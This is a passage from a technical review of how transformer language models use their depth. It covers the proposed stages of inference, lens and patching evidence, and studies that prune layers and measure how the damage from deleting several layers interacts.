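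This stage has the weakest evidence of the four. The probe's accuracy stayed below about 65 percent in all five models, on a yes-or-no question that guessing gets right half the time. The high entropy may also come partly from the lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the logit lens assumes an intermediate stream is already in the format the output matrix expects, so it will not detect progress that the middle layers make in another format. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which corrects for format, showed no such long stretch without progress.

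### Prediction ensembling

From about the midpoint, the entropy of the logit-lens predictions and their KL divergence from the model's final output both fall steadily. In the same region, Lad and colleagues find a growing number of prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few particular tokens. This stage is called "ensembling" because these neurons work better in groups, as in the "-ing" test.

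Researchers can find prediction neurons from a model's weights alone, without running the model. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed set of output weights, the vector it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Multiplying these weights by the output matrix gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, which is the neuron's direct effect on that token's score. For most neurons, these numbers are spread around zero without large outliers. A prediction neuron has a few large positive values and the rest close to zero, while a suppression neuron has a few large negative ones. Lad and colleagues identify both types by the distribution's kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) and skew (which side the longer tail is on).

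In the 2024 version of the study, prediction neurons were most common about 85 percent of the way through the model, or around layer 27 of 32. Their number rose as KL divergence fell. Microsoft's Phi models had far more of them than the others, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer, but Phi-1 had fewer than the other Phi models, and its KL divergence also fell more slowly. This would be expected if these neurons move the prediction toward its final form, but it is a correlation across only a few models.

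The logit lens and the neuron counts are not fully independent signs of this stage, because both use the output matrix. Both would change at the depth where layers begin to produce output in a format this matrix can decode. An early neuron that strongly favors some token, but acts through later layers, would not count as a prediction neuron. The midpoint could therefore mark a change in how the model encodes its prediction as well as in the computation it performs.

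### Residual sharpening

Around 90 percent of the way through the layers, prediction neurons become less common, yet the models keep approaching their final output, in some cases faster than before. Suppression neurons are most common in these last layers, where they outnumber prediction neurons. MLP outputs also grow in size there. Lad and colleagues speculate that the last layers delete features that earlier layers needed, lower the scores of unsuitable tokens and adjust the model's confidence.

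Sharpening does not always make a prediction more confident or more accurate. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the prediction rises again in the last layers, which suggests that these layers reduce overconfidence. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a 2023 logit-lens experiment in which the prompt contained misleading examples. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and declined in later ones.

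The evidence that suppression neurons cause the changes in the last layers is indirect. The number of these neurons and the size of the MLP output both grow in the layers where the prediction settles, but testing for a causal link would require switching the neurons off and checking whether the prediction still settles.

### Other accounts of the same layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the early layers differently, as part of a process they call "guess-then-refine". In their account, common tokens are the best guess when there is little context, and later layers replace them. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B and sorted each layer's top prediction by how common the token is in English Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most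 frequent tokens, compared with about 33 percent at the end. About 80 percent of these early predictions had changed by the final layer.

Some of this may come from the method. If the stream contains little information about the next token, the tuned lens can best approximate the final prediction with the model's average prediction, which favors common tokens. The lens would then produce these guesses whether or not the model was moving toward any token. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens and concluded that their results reflect information in the early layers.

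Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence for a change near the middle, because it does not depend on a lens alone. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with the options A to D, and sentences to label as positive or negative. According to the tuned lens, the valid options reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the models chose among them in the remaining layers. Gupta and colleagues then took the residual stream from the position where the model was about to label a sentence and patched it into the same layer at the answer position of an MMLU question. After a patch in an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still answered with one of the four letters. After a patch beyond the transition between the two stages, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The depth at which its answers changed closely matched the transition shown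 by the lens.

The patching result fits a two-stage account, but it implies a second stage that does something other than sharpen an almost finished prediction. In the sentiment task, the average rank of the two labels favored "positive" until the last layer. If the last layers determine the answer, they can matter a great deal for a particular question even when they matter little for most ordinary text.

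Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the internal vectors from each layer of Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and other models as input for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This agrees with the word-meaning probe of Lad and colleagues, and with the idea that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token at the expense of other tasks.

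Skean and colleagues also found that the middle layers of models trained to predict the next token compress their input. To measure this, they computed the dot products between all pairs of token vectors in a prompt, took the eigenvalues of the resulting table, scaled them to add up to 1, and calculated

S = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

where p(i) is the i-th scaled eigenvalue. If eight token vectors all point the same way, a single eigenvalue is 1 and S is 0. If they have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, every p(i) is 1/8 and S is log 8, about 2.08. In next-token models, S dips sharply in the middle layers, a pattern that Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. BERT, which fills in hidden words instead, shows a milder change. The same valley appears in image models that predict one piece of a picture after another, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective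 rather than to language.

Intermediate layers also did better than the final layer in Mamba, a model that has no attention. A peak in the middle layers therefore does not depend on the sequence of stages that Lad and colleagues propose, which begins with attention to nearby tokens.

Siji and colleagues found stage-like regions in protein models too, but with a different layout. All the models in their study that do not generate a protein strictly from left to right had two regions, one early and one late, where skipping a layer barely changed later computation at other positions. They consider this consistent with stages of inference, and suggest that the early region may refine features at each position separately before attention combines them. But detokenization does not predict an early region with weak effects, so the result supports the general idea that depth has regions but gives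 little support to the four specific stages.

### How firm the four stages are

Lad and colleagues give only approximate boundaries between the stages, such as "around the midpoint" or near a given percentage of depth, and the 2024 version of their paper assigns the word-joining heads to both of the first two stages. A deletion curve cannot show where feature engineering ends and prediction ensembling begins, because it is nearly flat on both sides of the boundary.

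Researchers have found block-like patterns by comparing the outputs of all pairs of layers using centered kernel alignment, a score that is high when inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other. Neighboring layers are bound to be somewhat similar, since each layer only adds to the stream it receives. The edges of the blocks are more informative, because a sudden drop in similarity means that the stream changed more than usual there, but they don't show what the layers on either side do.

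Csordás and colleagues dispute the interpretation of the attention measure. The share of attention on the previous five tokens could fall because later layers look further back, or because they spread their attention over more tokens. Suppose a head in an early layer puts 0.8 of its weight on those five tokens, and a head in a later layer puts 0.3 there. The later head's remaining 0.7 could rest on a single name 200 tokens earlier or be spread thinly across the whole text. The head would be fetching a specific fact in the first case and summarizing the context in the second, but the measure would be 0.3 in both.

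The shift from attention to MLPs in the data of Lad and colleagues is gradual, whereas one might expect a sudden change at a boundary between stages. GPT-2 does not follow this trend, and attention's share spikes in its final layers. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its output. The evidence for a change near the middle is stronger, because Csordás and colleagues also see one in how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the residual stream.

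Another weakness, which Lad and colleagues acknowledge, is that averages may hide differences between classes of token. If the prediction for each token settled abruptly, but at a different layer each time, the average would decline smoothly and seem to show a long stage that no single token goes through. Measurements by Gupta and colleagues lend some support to this concern. The models they studied predicted function words and punctuation in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. A verb might still be in its "feature engineering" phase at a layer where the prediction of a comma was already complete.

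### Layers that every behavior shares

Every behavior needs the first layer, so deleting it provides no information specific to any one behavior. If the division into stages is even roughly right, the same is true of the other layers that process the input or finalize the output. Deleting one of them would break recitation, translation and arithmetic alike, without showing how much more depth arithmetic needs than other tasks.

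Suppose that in a 32-layer model, every behavior requires layers 1 to 3 and 30 to 32. Completing a common phrase also requires layer 12, and one kind of arithmetic also requires layers 12 to 17. Deletion experiments would show that the phrase needs 7 layers and the arithmetic 12, so the arithmetic would look less than twice as deep. Excluding the six layers that every behavior requires, the counts are 1 and 6. The difference is 5 layers either way, so differences are safer to interpret than ratios or totals.

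The total number of layers a behavior needs is the useful figure for someone who wants to run a shorter model, because that model has to keep the shared layers. Someone who wants to know how much extra computation the behavior needs should exclude the shared layers, because any alternative behavior would use them too.

Subtracting the shared layers works only if they do nothing specific to the behavior. An early layer might join word pieces for every task and also detect that the prompt is an addition problem. Deleting it would destroy both functions, and the failure on every task would hide the layer's specific role in addition. The subtraction would then exclude a layer that contributed to the arithmetic, and the estimate would be too low.

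The set of shared layers may also vary with the input. A sentence of single-token words needs less detokenization than one full of rare names. The last layers run for every token, but a prediction already settled by the middle layers may not need them. The evidence that every behavior shares the last stage is weaker than the evidence for the first layer, since GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions when their last two layers were swapped.

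Activation patching can examine these layers without disabling the functions that all behaviors share. The inserted vector comes from a normal run of the same model, so it has the format that later layers normally receive, and only its content differs. Busigin and Pinter could therefore study how an early layer joins words while the rest of the network still worked. They also built a probe that predicts from early-layer activations whether detokenization has succeeded, with a score of 0.94 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a deletion, such a probe might distinguish a model that can no longer assemble its input from one that has lost a particular skill, provided the probe still works on the altered activations.

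## Removing many deep layers at once

A model that still works after losing any one of its middle layers may fail after losing ten of them at once. The more layers it can lose at once while keeping a behavior, the lower the upper limit on the depth that behavior needs.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed runs of consecutive layers from seven open models to learn where language models store knowledge. They reasoned that if a model answers questions equally well without a layer, it doesn't need that layer's weights to store the knowledge the questions test.

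Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) had already removed layers in bulk from BERT-style models of a few hundred million parameters in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*. According to Gromov and colleagues, dropping the final layers and then fine-tuning worked best in that study. Gromov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for much larger models, except that they found the last layer indispensable.

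### Finding the run that changes the stream least

The method compares the residual stream just before a run of n layers with the stream just after it. If x and y are these two vectors, the angular distance between them is

d(x, y) = (1/π) · arccos(x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

The angular distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. In the toy network, the stream goes from (2, 1) to (2, 2) to (2, 4), so the angular distance is about 0.10 across each of layers 2 and 3 and about 0.20 across both together.

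Gromov and colleagues measured the distance at the last token of each text, the only position whose vector depends on the whole text, and averaged it over many texts from C4, a collection of web pages. For each n, they tried every starting layer and removed the run of n layers with the smallest distance.

This choice rests on the idea that layers refine the stream gradually. If the stream changes only slowly beyond some depth, the layer after the gap receives nearly the input it would have received anyway. Gromov and colleagues also expected deep runs to be safer to remove, because a gap disturbs every layer after it and a deep gap has fewer layers after it. Self-repair by later layers would have the opposite effect. In most of the seven models, the smallest distances were among the deeper layers, though runs that included the final layer had some of the largest. Unusually, the two Qwen models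 also had shallow runs that changed the stream very little.

After removing a run of layers, Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to repair it, a step they call healing. They trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4 with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices. They added these matrices only to the MLPs.

### Question answering holds up, then collapses

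Gromov and colleagues mainly used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. As they removed longer runs of layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The point at which it dropped varied widely between models.

| Model | Layers | Share removed at collapse | Layers removed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22 and 36–44 |
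| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen 7B and 14B (first generation) | 32 and 40 | 20% | 6 and 8 |

Llama-2-70B could lose roughly half of its 80 layers and answer MMLU questions almost as well as before. Fine-tuning the model after the removal raised scores modestly and slightly delayed their collapse as more layers were removed. It helped more on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models tolerate less removal because they were trained longer relative to their size, which left their weights less redundant, or because they have fewer layers.

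They also tried a cruder rule, which removes the n layers just before the last one without measuring anything. On Llama-2-70B, accuracy without repair fell quickly toward chance. With repair, it nearly matched that of the distance-based choice.

### Next-token loss rises without a jump

Gromov and colleagues also measured the same models' next-token loss on C4 text. Without repair, the loss rose to the level of random guessing at about the point where the test scores collapsed. With repair, it rose slowly and steadily and stayed close to the intact model's loss, even as MMLU accuracy fell to chance. In Llama-2-70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80 percent of the layers were gone.

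The repaired loss probably makes the shortened models look better than they are, because Gromov and colleagues trained them on C4 and then tested them on a separate part of it. Even so, the steady rise in loss shows that removing layers makes the models worse before their test scores drop.

To find out what the deep layers are for, Gromov and colleagues tested pruned versions of Llama-2-70B on two benchmarks that they class as reasoning: GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes. Scores on both fell as soon as any layers were missing, but scores on MMLU stayed flat when the models wrote out a chain of thought before answering. They take these results as initial evidence that deep layers matter for higher-level reasoning, and that errors do not simply accumulate whenever a model writes many tokens. The chain-of-thought result is a weak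 test of the second claim. The intact model scored only about 43 percent with a chain of thought, compared with about 69 percent when it answered directly, so its score had much less room to fall.

### Ranking layers by their influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ran a similar experiment at almost the same time. They scored each layer separately with what they call block influence:

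BI = 1 − the average cosine similarity between the stream entering the layer and the stream leaving it

A layer's block influence score is an average over all tokens in a sample of books. The layers with the lowest scores were then deleted in one step, whether or not they were adjacent, and without fine-tuning. In the toy network, layers 2 and 3 both have a block influence of about 0.05.

Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU score only slightly, from 55.0 to 54.7 according to the table of results or 52.2 according to the text. Its average across 13 benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 50.5. Removing about 27 percent of Llama-2-7B's parameters lowered its MMLU score by less than two points, but its HellaSwag score fell from 71.3 to 53.0, and its score on XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news story, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Llama-2-7B could still answer MMLU's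 multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but it could no longer write a usable summary. Men and colleagues also found that MMLU scores drop suddenly once a certain number of layers are removed. They don't fully explain why removing layers does more damage to tasks that require writing.

Deep layers tend to have low block influence partly because the stream grows longer with depth while each layer's addition stays about the same size, as Men and colleagues derive for a network with random weights. Suppose the stream has length √L after L layers, and the next layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The block influence of that layer is then 1 − √(L/(L+1)), which is 0.29 for L = 1 and 0.016 for L = 30. Both layers add a vector of the same length, but the deeper one's score is about 18 times lower. A low score is still informative, because later layers read a normalized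 copy of the stream, so a small turn in its direction is a small change to their input. But the architecture alone can produce a low score, even in an untrained network.

The last layer is an exception to this reasoning, which predicts that it should be the most expendable. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4 on a sample of 100 texts. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention step left it at 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP is effectively part of the output step that turns the stream into token scores.

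### Removing one layer at a time

In *SLEB*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) first used a similarity score much like block influence to choose which layers to remove from the 2022 models OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B. Perplexity rose sharply, which they attribute to small changes in early layers growing as later layers process them. They then scored each layer by the model's loss without it. For OPT-6.7B, this score picked layers 3 to 8 and layer 10. Removing any one of these layers did little harm, but removing nearly all of them together did a lot.

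Their final method, SLEB, is greedy. It deletes the layer whose removal raises the loss least, scores every remaining layer again in the shortened model, and repeats. Choosing 7 of 32 layers this way takes 32 + 31 + … + 26 = 203 evaluations. In OPT-6.7B, it removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order, so the deletions were spread across the stack.

Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results describe the original weights. Removing 20 percent of Llama-2-70B's layers raised its perplexity on C4 from 5.7 to 7.3 and lowered its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 76.6 to 70.8 percent. The losses were larger in Llama-2-7B, where perplexity rose from 7.3 to 12.3 and accuracy fell from 69.0 to 56.8 percent. SLEB mostly removed early layers from OPT-13B, but middle and late ones from Llama-2-13B. In the two OPT models Song and colleagues tested, perplexity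 rose considerably as they removed longer runs of consecutive layers, even when they chose the best run. The success of Gromov and colleagues in removing one long run therefore depended on measuring accuracy rather than perplexity, or on repairing the model.

### Results on newer models

The early studies used models released in 2023 or before. In some newer models, the least influential layers are not the deep ones. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) reports that block influence selects layers 21 to 30 (counting from 0) in Llama-2-7B and almost the same range in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, ten of the eleven selected layers are between 4 and 15.

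Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model that mixes two kinds of attention, departs further from the pattern. Su and colleagues used a criterion close to that of Gromov and colleagues, removing the run of consecutive layers whose input and output are most similar, and it selected the first layers of the model. When they instead chose layers by the loss of the shortened and repaired model, perplexity was less than half of what the similarity criterion gave, whether they removed 25 or 37.5 percent of the layers.

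Their exhaustive search, which removes layers in pairs, also shows how much damage is unavoidable without repair. In Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model with 40 layers, removing the eight least harmful layers raised perplexity from 15.0 to 23.1. In Qwen3-1.7B, with 28 layers, removing eight raised it from 26.5 to 73.4. Newer models do not seem easier to shorten, at least by this measure.

The best layers to remove also depend on whether the goal is low perplexity or high accuracy. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, slightly disturbed the stream entering each layer, measured how much the relative error grew or shrank across the layer, and removed the layers that changed it least. With eight layers removed from Llama-2-7B, this method gave 1.6 times lower perplexity than choosing layers by block influence, but block influence preserved more accuracy on downstream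 tests. A mixture of the two scores did best on both perplexity and accuracy.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of each model's layers and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers that the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 percent of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only about 63 percent of its performance on tasks that require writing. To give the pruned models the best chance of recovering, they then trained all the weights on solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent when intact, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1 percent.

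Much longer training did not close the gap in the one public model Shrestha and colleagues could test. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has 16 layers, half as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and its developers trained it to imitate the full model on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it solved 23.9 percent of GSM8K problems, about half as many as the unpruned model. Its developers report better results after additional training on math and code, so this result does not show that 16 layers are too few.

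### From "removable" to "not needed"

A workshop abstract for *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* described weights whose removal leaves answers unchanged as "likely not useful for storing knowledge". The full paper claims only that such weights are not necessary for the knowledge the test requires. The experiment can support only this weaker claim, since a model may be able to do without a layer that it normally uses.

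Multiple-choice scores can also hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose the intact model gives the right option a probability of 0.9, and the pruned model gives it 0.3 and each of the three others about 0.23. Both models answer correctly, but the loss on that answer has risen from 0.11 to 1.20. If the right option's probability then falls to 0.24, at least one wrong option overtakes it. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the right options' leads shrink, then drop suddenly when many of them lose their lead at about the same time. This cannot be the full explanation, because HellaSwag is also multiple-choice and its scores fell immediately.

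Averaging over many benchmarks can also make removing layers look less harmful than it is. Before Men and colleagues removed any layers, Llama-2-7B scored 33.0 on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, and 50.0 on WSC, which has two. Both scores were already at the level of guessing, so neither could fall much. Even on MMLU, where the full model scored 45.4, a model guessing at random would score about 25, or 55 percent of the original.

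Repair raises a different difficulty. If the fine-tuned model answers correctly, the remaining layers may have held the knowledge all along or may have learned it during repair. Gromov and colleagues argue that repair only smooths the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, and cite as evidence that two quite different ways of choosing which layers to delete gave similar results after repair. The size of the repair supports their argument at least for Llama-2-7B, where they used rank-2 adapters with fewer than 3 million trainable parameters, which can hardly store a broad range of facts from web text. They chose the rank by MMLU accuracy, the same measure they report, so the repaired scores may be slightly too high.

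The best evidence against relearning is that, with the distance-based choice of layers, MMLU accuracy stayed flat over a long range of removals even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then added only a little. The crude rule of removing the deepest layers lacks this support because it performed poorly until fine-tuning.

For GSM8K, the depth estimate depends almost entirely on whether the model is fine-tuned after layers are removed. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers left it unable to solve the problems, which would suggest that they need more than the 24 remaining layers. After fine-tuning, those 24 layers solved half of the problems. Either the remaining layers learned part of the skill during fine-tuning, or they already had it but could not use it with the other layers missing. In both cases, the initial failure is a poor estimate of the depth the task requires.

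The collapse point also depends on how the removed layers are chosen. On Llama-2-7B, Gromov and colleagues found that removing random or shallow layers lowered MMLU accuracy more than their own method did. A better method might remove more layers before accuracy collapses, so the behavior may need fewer layers than the collapse point suggests.

### Two readings of the same result

Gromov and colleagues conclude that either current training methods don't properly use the weights in deep layers or shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge, though both could be true.

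The steady rise in next-token loss and the immediate damage on GSM8K contradict the strongest form of the first reading, that deep layers do almost nothing. A milder version, that deep layers contribute less than they could, fits the evidence. Gromov and colleagues suggest training models with methods that force all layers to contribute, such as dropping random layers. If a model trained this way scored higher than a normally trained one and lost more performance when its deep layers were removed, that would support the first reading.

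The second reading has less direct support than it seems to. Removing shallow layers from Llama-2-7B hurt MMLU accuracy more than removing deep ones, but shallow layers prepare the input for every task, so this would happen wherever the facts were stored. Gromov and colleagues cite earlier work that placed factual knowledge in the middle layers and other work that placed it in the last ones.

The sudden collapse in accuracy is also hard to explain as a failure to retrieve stored facts. If different facts sat in different layers, accuracy should decline gradually as more layers are removed. A drop straight to guessing looks more like the loss of something every question needs, such as reading the options or turning a choice into one of the letters A to D. Gupta and colleagues found that models settle on one of those letters only in the second half of the stack. If the collapse comes from losing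 that ability, Llama-2-70B needs its 40 or so layers to answer MMLU questions in the test's format, and the facts may be available much earlier.

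## Why the damage from several deleted layers does not add up

A deletion curve shows the damage from removing each layer alone, which probably doesn't add up when several layers are removed together. Basu and colleagues found 21 layers in Llama-2-7B that each raise perplexity by less than 0.5 when removed alone. If these increases added up, removing eight of the layers would raise perplexity by less than 4. Their best method for choosing eight layers left the model with a perplexity of 14.2. Earlier studies measured between 7 and 8 for the intact model, though on other texts, so the increase was probably more than 6. An experimenter therefore can't rely on the curve to estimate needed depth by adding the smallest increases until they reach some limit and counting the layers left.

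### Testing every combination

Su and colleagues measured how much the damage from deleting several layer groups together differs from the sum of the damage from deleting each group alone, using their exhaustive search of about 53,000 pruned models. The search covered every combination of up to six two-layer groups in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and of up to four in Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,892 such combinations. In Qwen3-1.7B they also tried every combination of up to three single layers and saw the same kinds of interaction. They scored every pruned model with and without a repair.

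The damage from deleting a combination of layers is the rise in average loss per token on 16 passages from WikiText-2, each 256 tokens long. This is a small sample, and the best combination was the same on 16 other passages in only 13 of 17 settings. With 64 passages, agreement rose to 100 percent in the two models checked.

### Individual and interaction terms

Su and colleagues split the cost c of removing several groups into separate terms. Each group has an individual term, which is the cost of removing it alone. Each pair of groups has an interaction term, which is the part of their joint cost that the individual terms do not explain:

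μ(i, j) = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

Sets of three or more groups also have interaction terms. Each term is the damage from deleting the whole set minus the terms of all its smaller subsets. The damage from separate deletions adds up exactly only if every interaction term is zero.

Suppose removing one group of layers raises the loss by 0.10 nats, removing another raises it by 0.15, and removing both raises it by 0.60. The interaction is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.15 = +0.35. Adding the two separate increases would predict a 28 percent rise in perplexity, but the actual rise is 82 percent.

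Now suppose removing either of two groups of layers alone raises the loss by 5 nats, and removing both raises it by 5.5. The interaction is 5.5 − 5 − 5 = −4.5. An increase of 5 nats multiplies perplexity by about 148, so removing either group breaks the model, and removing the other group as well cannot make it much worse. If the increases did add up to 10, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B would be about 300,000, more than twice what it would be if the model gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

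Interactions can also be negative in a model that still works, when one layer builds on another. In the toy network, the damage is 2 from removing layer 2 or layer 3 alone and 3 from removing both, so the interaction is 3 − (2 + 2) = −1.

Su and colleagues measured the overall size of these errors as the average gap between the damage from removing groups together and the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, expressed as a share of the average joint damage. As the number of removed groups increased from two to six, this share rose from 21 to 50 percent in Qwen3-1.7B, from 15 to 31 percent in Gemma-3-4B, and from 7 to 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-14B, it rose from 11 to 22 percent between two and four groups. The sum is therefore least reliable when many layers are missing, which is when an estimate of needed depth would use it.

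### Critical layers

Su and colleagues call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity (a loss increase above 0.69 nats). They found four critical groups in Qwen3-1.7B, five in Gemma-3-4B, and three each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, usually among the first groups. Each group has two layers, so six to ten layers per model belong to critical groups, although a group can be critical because of only one of its layers. For any number of removed groups, the combination that raises the loss least (the optimum) keeps all the critical ones.

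Critical groups have large negative interactions, like the pair whose joint damage is 5.5 instead of 10. These interactions can cause large errors in a method that predicts joint damage from individual groups and pairs alone. Suppose the damage is 5 from deleting any one of four groups and 5.5 from deleting any two. The individual damages add up to 20, and the six pair interactions of −4.5 add up to −27, so the method predicts a joint damage of −7, as if removing all four would greatly improve the model. When Su and colleagues selected groups with a pairwise prediction of this kind, the result was 189 to 226,000 times worse than the optimum.

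### Neighboring layers cost more together

Pair interactions among the non-critical groups are positive, so removing two groups does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The extra damage is largest for neighboring groups and fades roughly exponentially with distance. The distance over which it falls to about 37 percent of its value ranges from 2.9 layers in Gemma-3-4B to 6.4 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Little of it remains beyond about ten layers. By these fits, two groups six layers apart interact about a quarter as strongly as adjacent groups in Gemma, and a little over half as strongly in Llama.

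When three groups of layers are deleted, interactions between pairs of groups account for 52 to 76 percent of the difference between the total damage and the sum of the damage from deleting each group alone. Interactions among three or more nearby groups grow as more layers are deleted.

Deleting layers in a single run adds the most extra loss because the deleted layers are as close together as possible. Suppose the interaction adds 0.30 to the loss for adjacent groups, 0.15 for groups two steps apart, and 0.075 for groups three steps apart. A run of four groups contains three adjacent pairs, two pairs at two steps and one at three, for a total of 1.275. Two runs of two groups, far from each other, contain only two adjacent pairs, for a total of 0.60. If the losses from deleting each group alone are the same in both cases, the single run gives about twice the perplexity.

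When Su and colleagues removed four or more groups without repair, the best set they found always consisted of two or three separate runs. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was after removing the best single run than after removing the best set.

| Model | 3 groups removed | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
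| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

These results help explain why Song and colleagues saw perplexity rise so much when they removed long runs of layers from the OPT models. Experiments that remove one run without repair therefore overstate how many layers a model needs to predict text well.

Removing the layers that do the least damage when deleted individually has a similar problem, because the least damaging groups tend to lie close together. With four groups removed, this method's perplexity was 33 percent above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581 percent above it on Gemma-3-4B. SLEB accounts for interactions by rescoring the remaining layers after each deletion, and it found the optimum in 13 of 20 cases. It cannot restore a deleted layer, though, and in three of its seven misses the optimum kept a group that SLEB had already removed.

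### Tests of why neighbors interact

Su and colleagues tested five explanations for the extra cost, and only one received any support.

Replacing each group of layers with its average contribution did not reduce the interaction between neighbors, which was +0.55 with mean replacement and +0.38 with deletion. Mean replacement should have removed most of the interaction if it arose because deleting two neighboring layers pushes the residual stream further from anything the later layers received in training. The extra damage therefore comes from losing what the layers compute from the particular input.

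Self-repair would also make deleting several layers together more damaging, because the layers that compensate may be deleted too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined this effect in attention heads rather than whole layers, using a known circuit in which three heads move a name to the answer and backup heads take over if those are removed. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right answer by 0.28. Removing the main and backup heads together changed it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 sum of the eleven heads' individual effects. In a random set of the same size, the effects roughly added up.

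For whole layers, Su and colleagues measured how much of a removed group's contribution the later layers restored. This share was only weakly related to the size of the interactions (a rank correlation of 0.17), while the distance between groups predicted that size much better (0.72). Self-repair therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the interactions. But the measure counts everything the later layers restore, whether or not it matters for the prediction.

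The extra damage might also come from the loss function, even if the layers do not interact. Suppose the right token's logit is 2 higher than that of its only rival, which gives a loss of 0.13. Reducing the lead to 1 raises the loss by 0.19, and reducing it to 0 raises it by 0.57. Two deletions that each reduce the lead by 1 would therefore have an interaction of about +0.19, even though their effects on the logits add up.

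Su and colleagues found two problems with this explanation. The effects on the logits do not add up, since the joint change differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50 to 70 percent. The curvature of the loss also contributed +0.24 between groups that are far apart, where the measured interaction is zero.

There is some evidence that neighboring groups of layers interact because they do similar work, so one can partly cover for the other. Su and colleagues compared the groups' contributions using centered kernel alignment. Among pairs of groups the same distance apart, those with more similar contributions interacted more strongly in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.36. The relationship was weak in Qwen3-14B (0.11) and absent in Gemma-3-4B (−0.06). It is still unclear why neighbors interact in all four models.

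The sign of these interactions is also evidence about serial depth. If neighboring layers mostly formed chains in which each step needed the one before, deleting a second layer from a chain would add little damage, and the interactions would tend to be negative. *Accordion* (2026) found such a case in a model that runs some of its layers more than once. Skipping the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss per token by a total of 0.0247, but skipping all three together raised it by only 0.0081. The positive interactions in ordinary models suggest that neighboring layers compensate for one another more than they depend on one another. These interactions are averages over Wikipedia text, so a few tokens could still depend on long chains.

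### How linear repair changes the best choice

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, introduced the linear repair that Su and colleagues used. Let m be the MLP output of the last layer kept before the run, y the rest of the stream at that point, and h the stream after the run, all in the intact model. The repair uses the matrix T that minimizes the sum, over all tokens in a small sample of text, of

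‖m·T + y − h‖²

In the pruned model, the last kept layer adds m·T to the stream instead of m.

Suppose m is a single number, equal to 1, 2 and 3 at three tokens, and the run would have added 2, 4 and 6. The kept layer now has to output 3, 6 and 9, which T = 3 achieves exactly. If the run would have added 12 instead of 6 at the last token, the targets are 3, 6 and 15. The best T is then about 4.3, which gives 4.3, 8.6 and 12.9, wrong at all three tokens. A linear map can reproduce what a run does routinely but not what it does in exceptional cases. It also works on each token separately, so it cannot bring in information from earlier tokens as the removed attention steps did.

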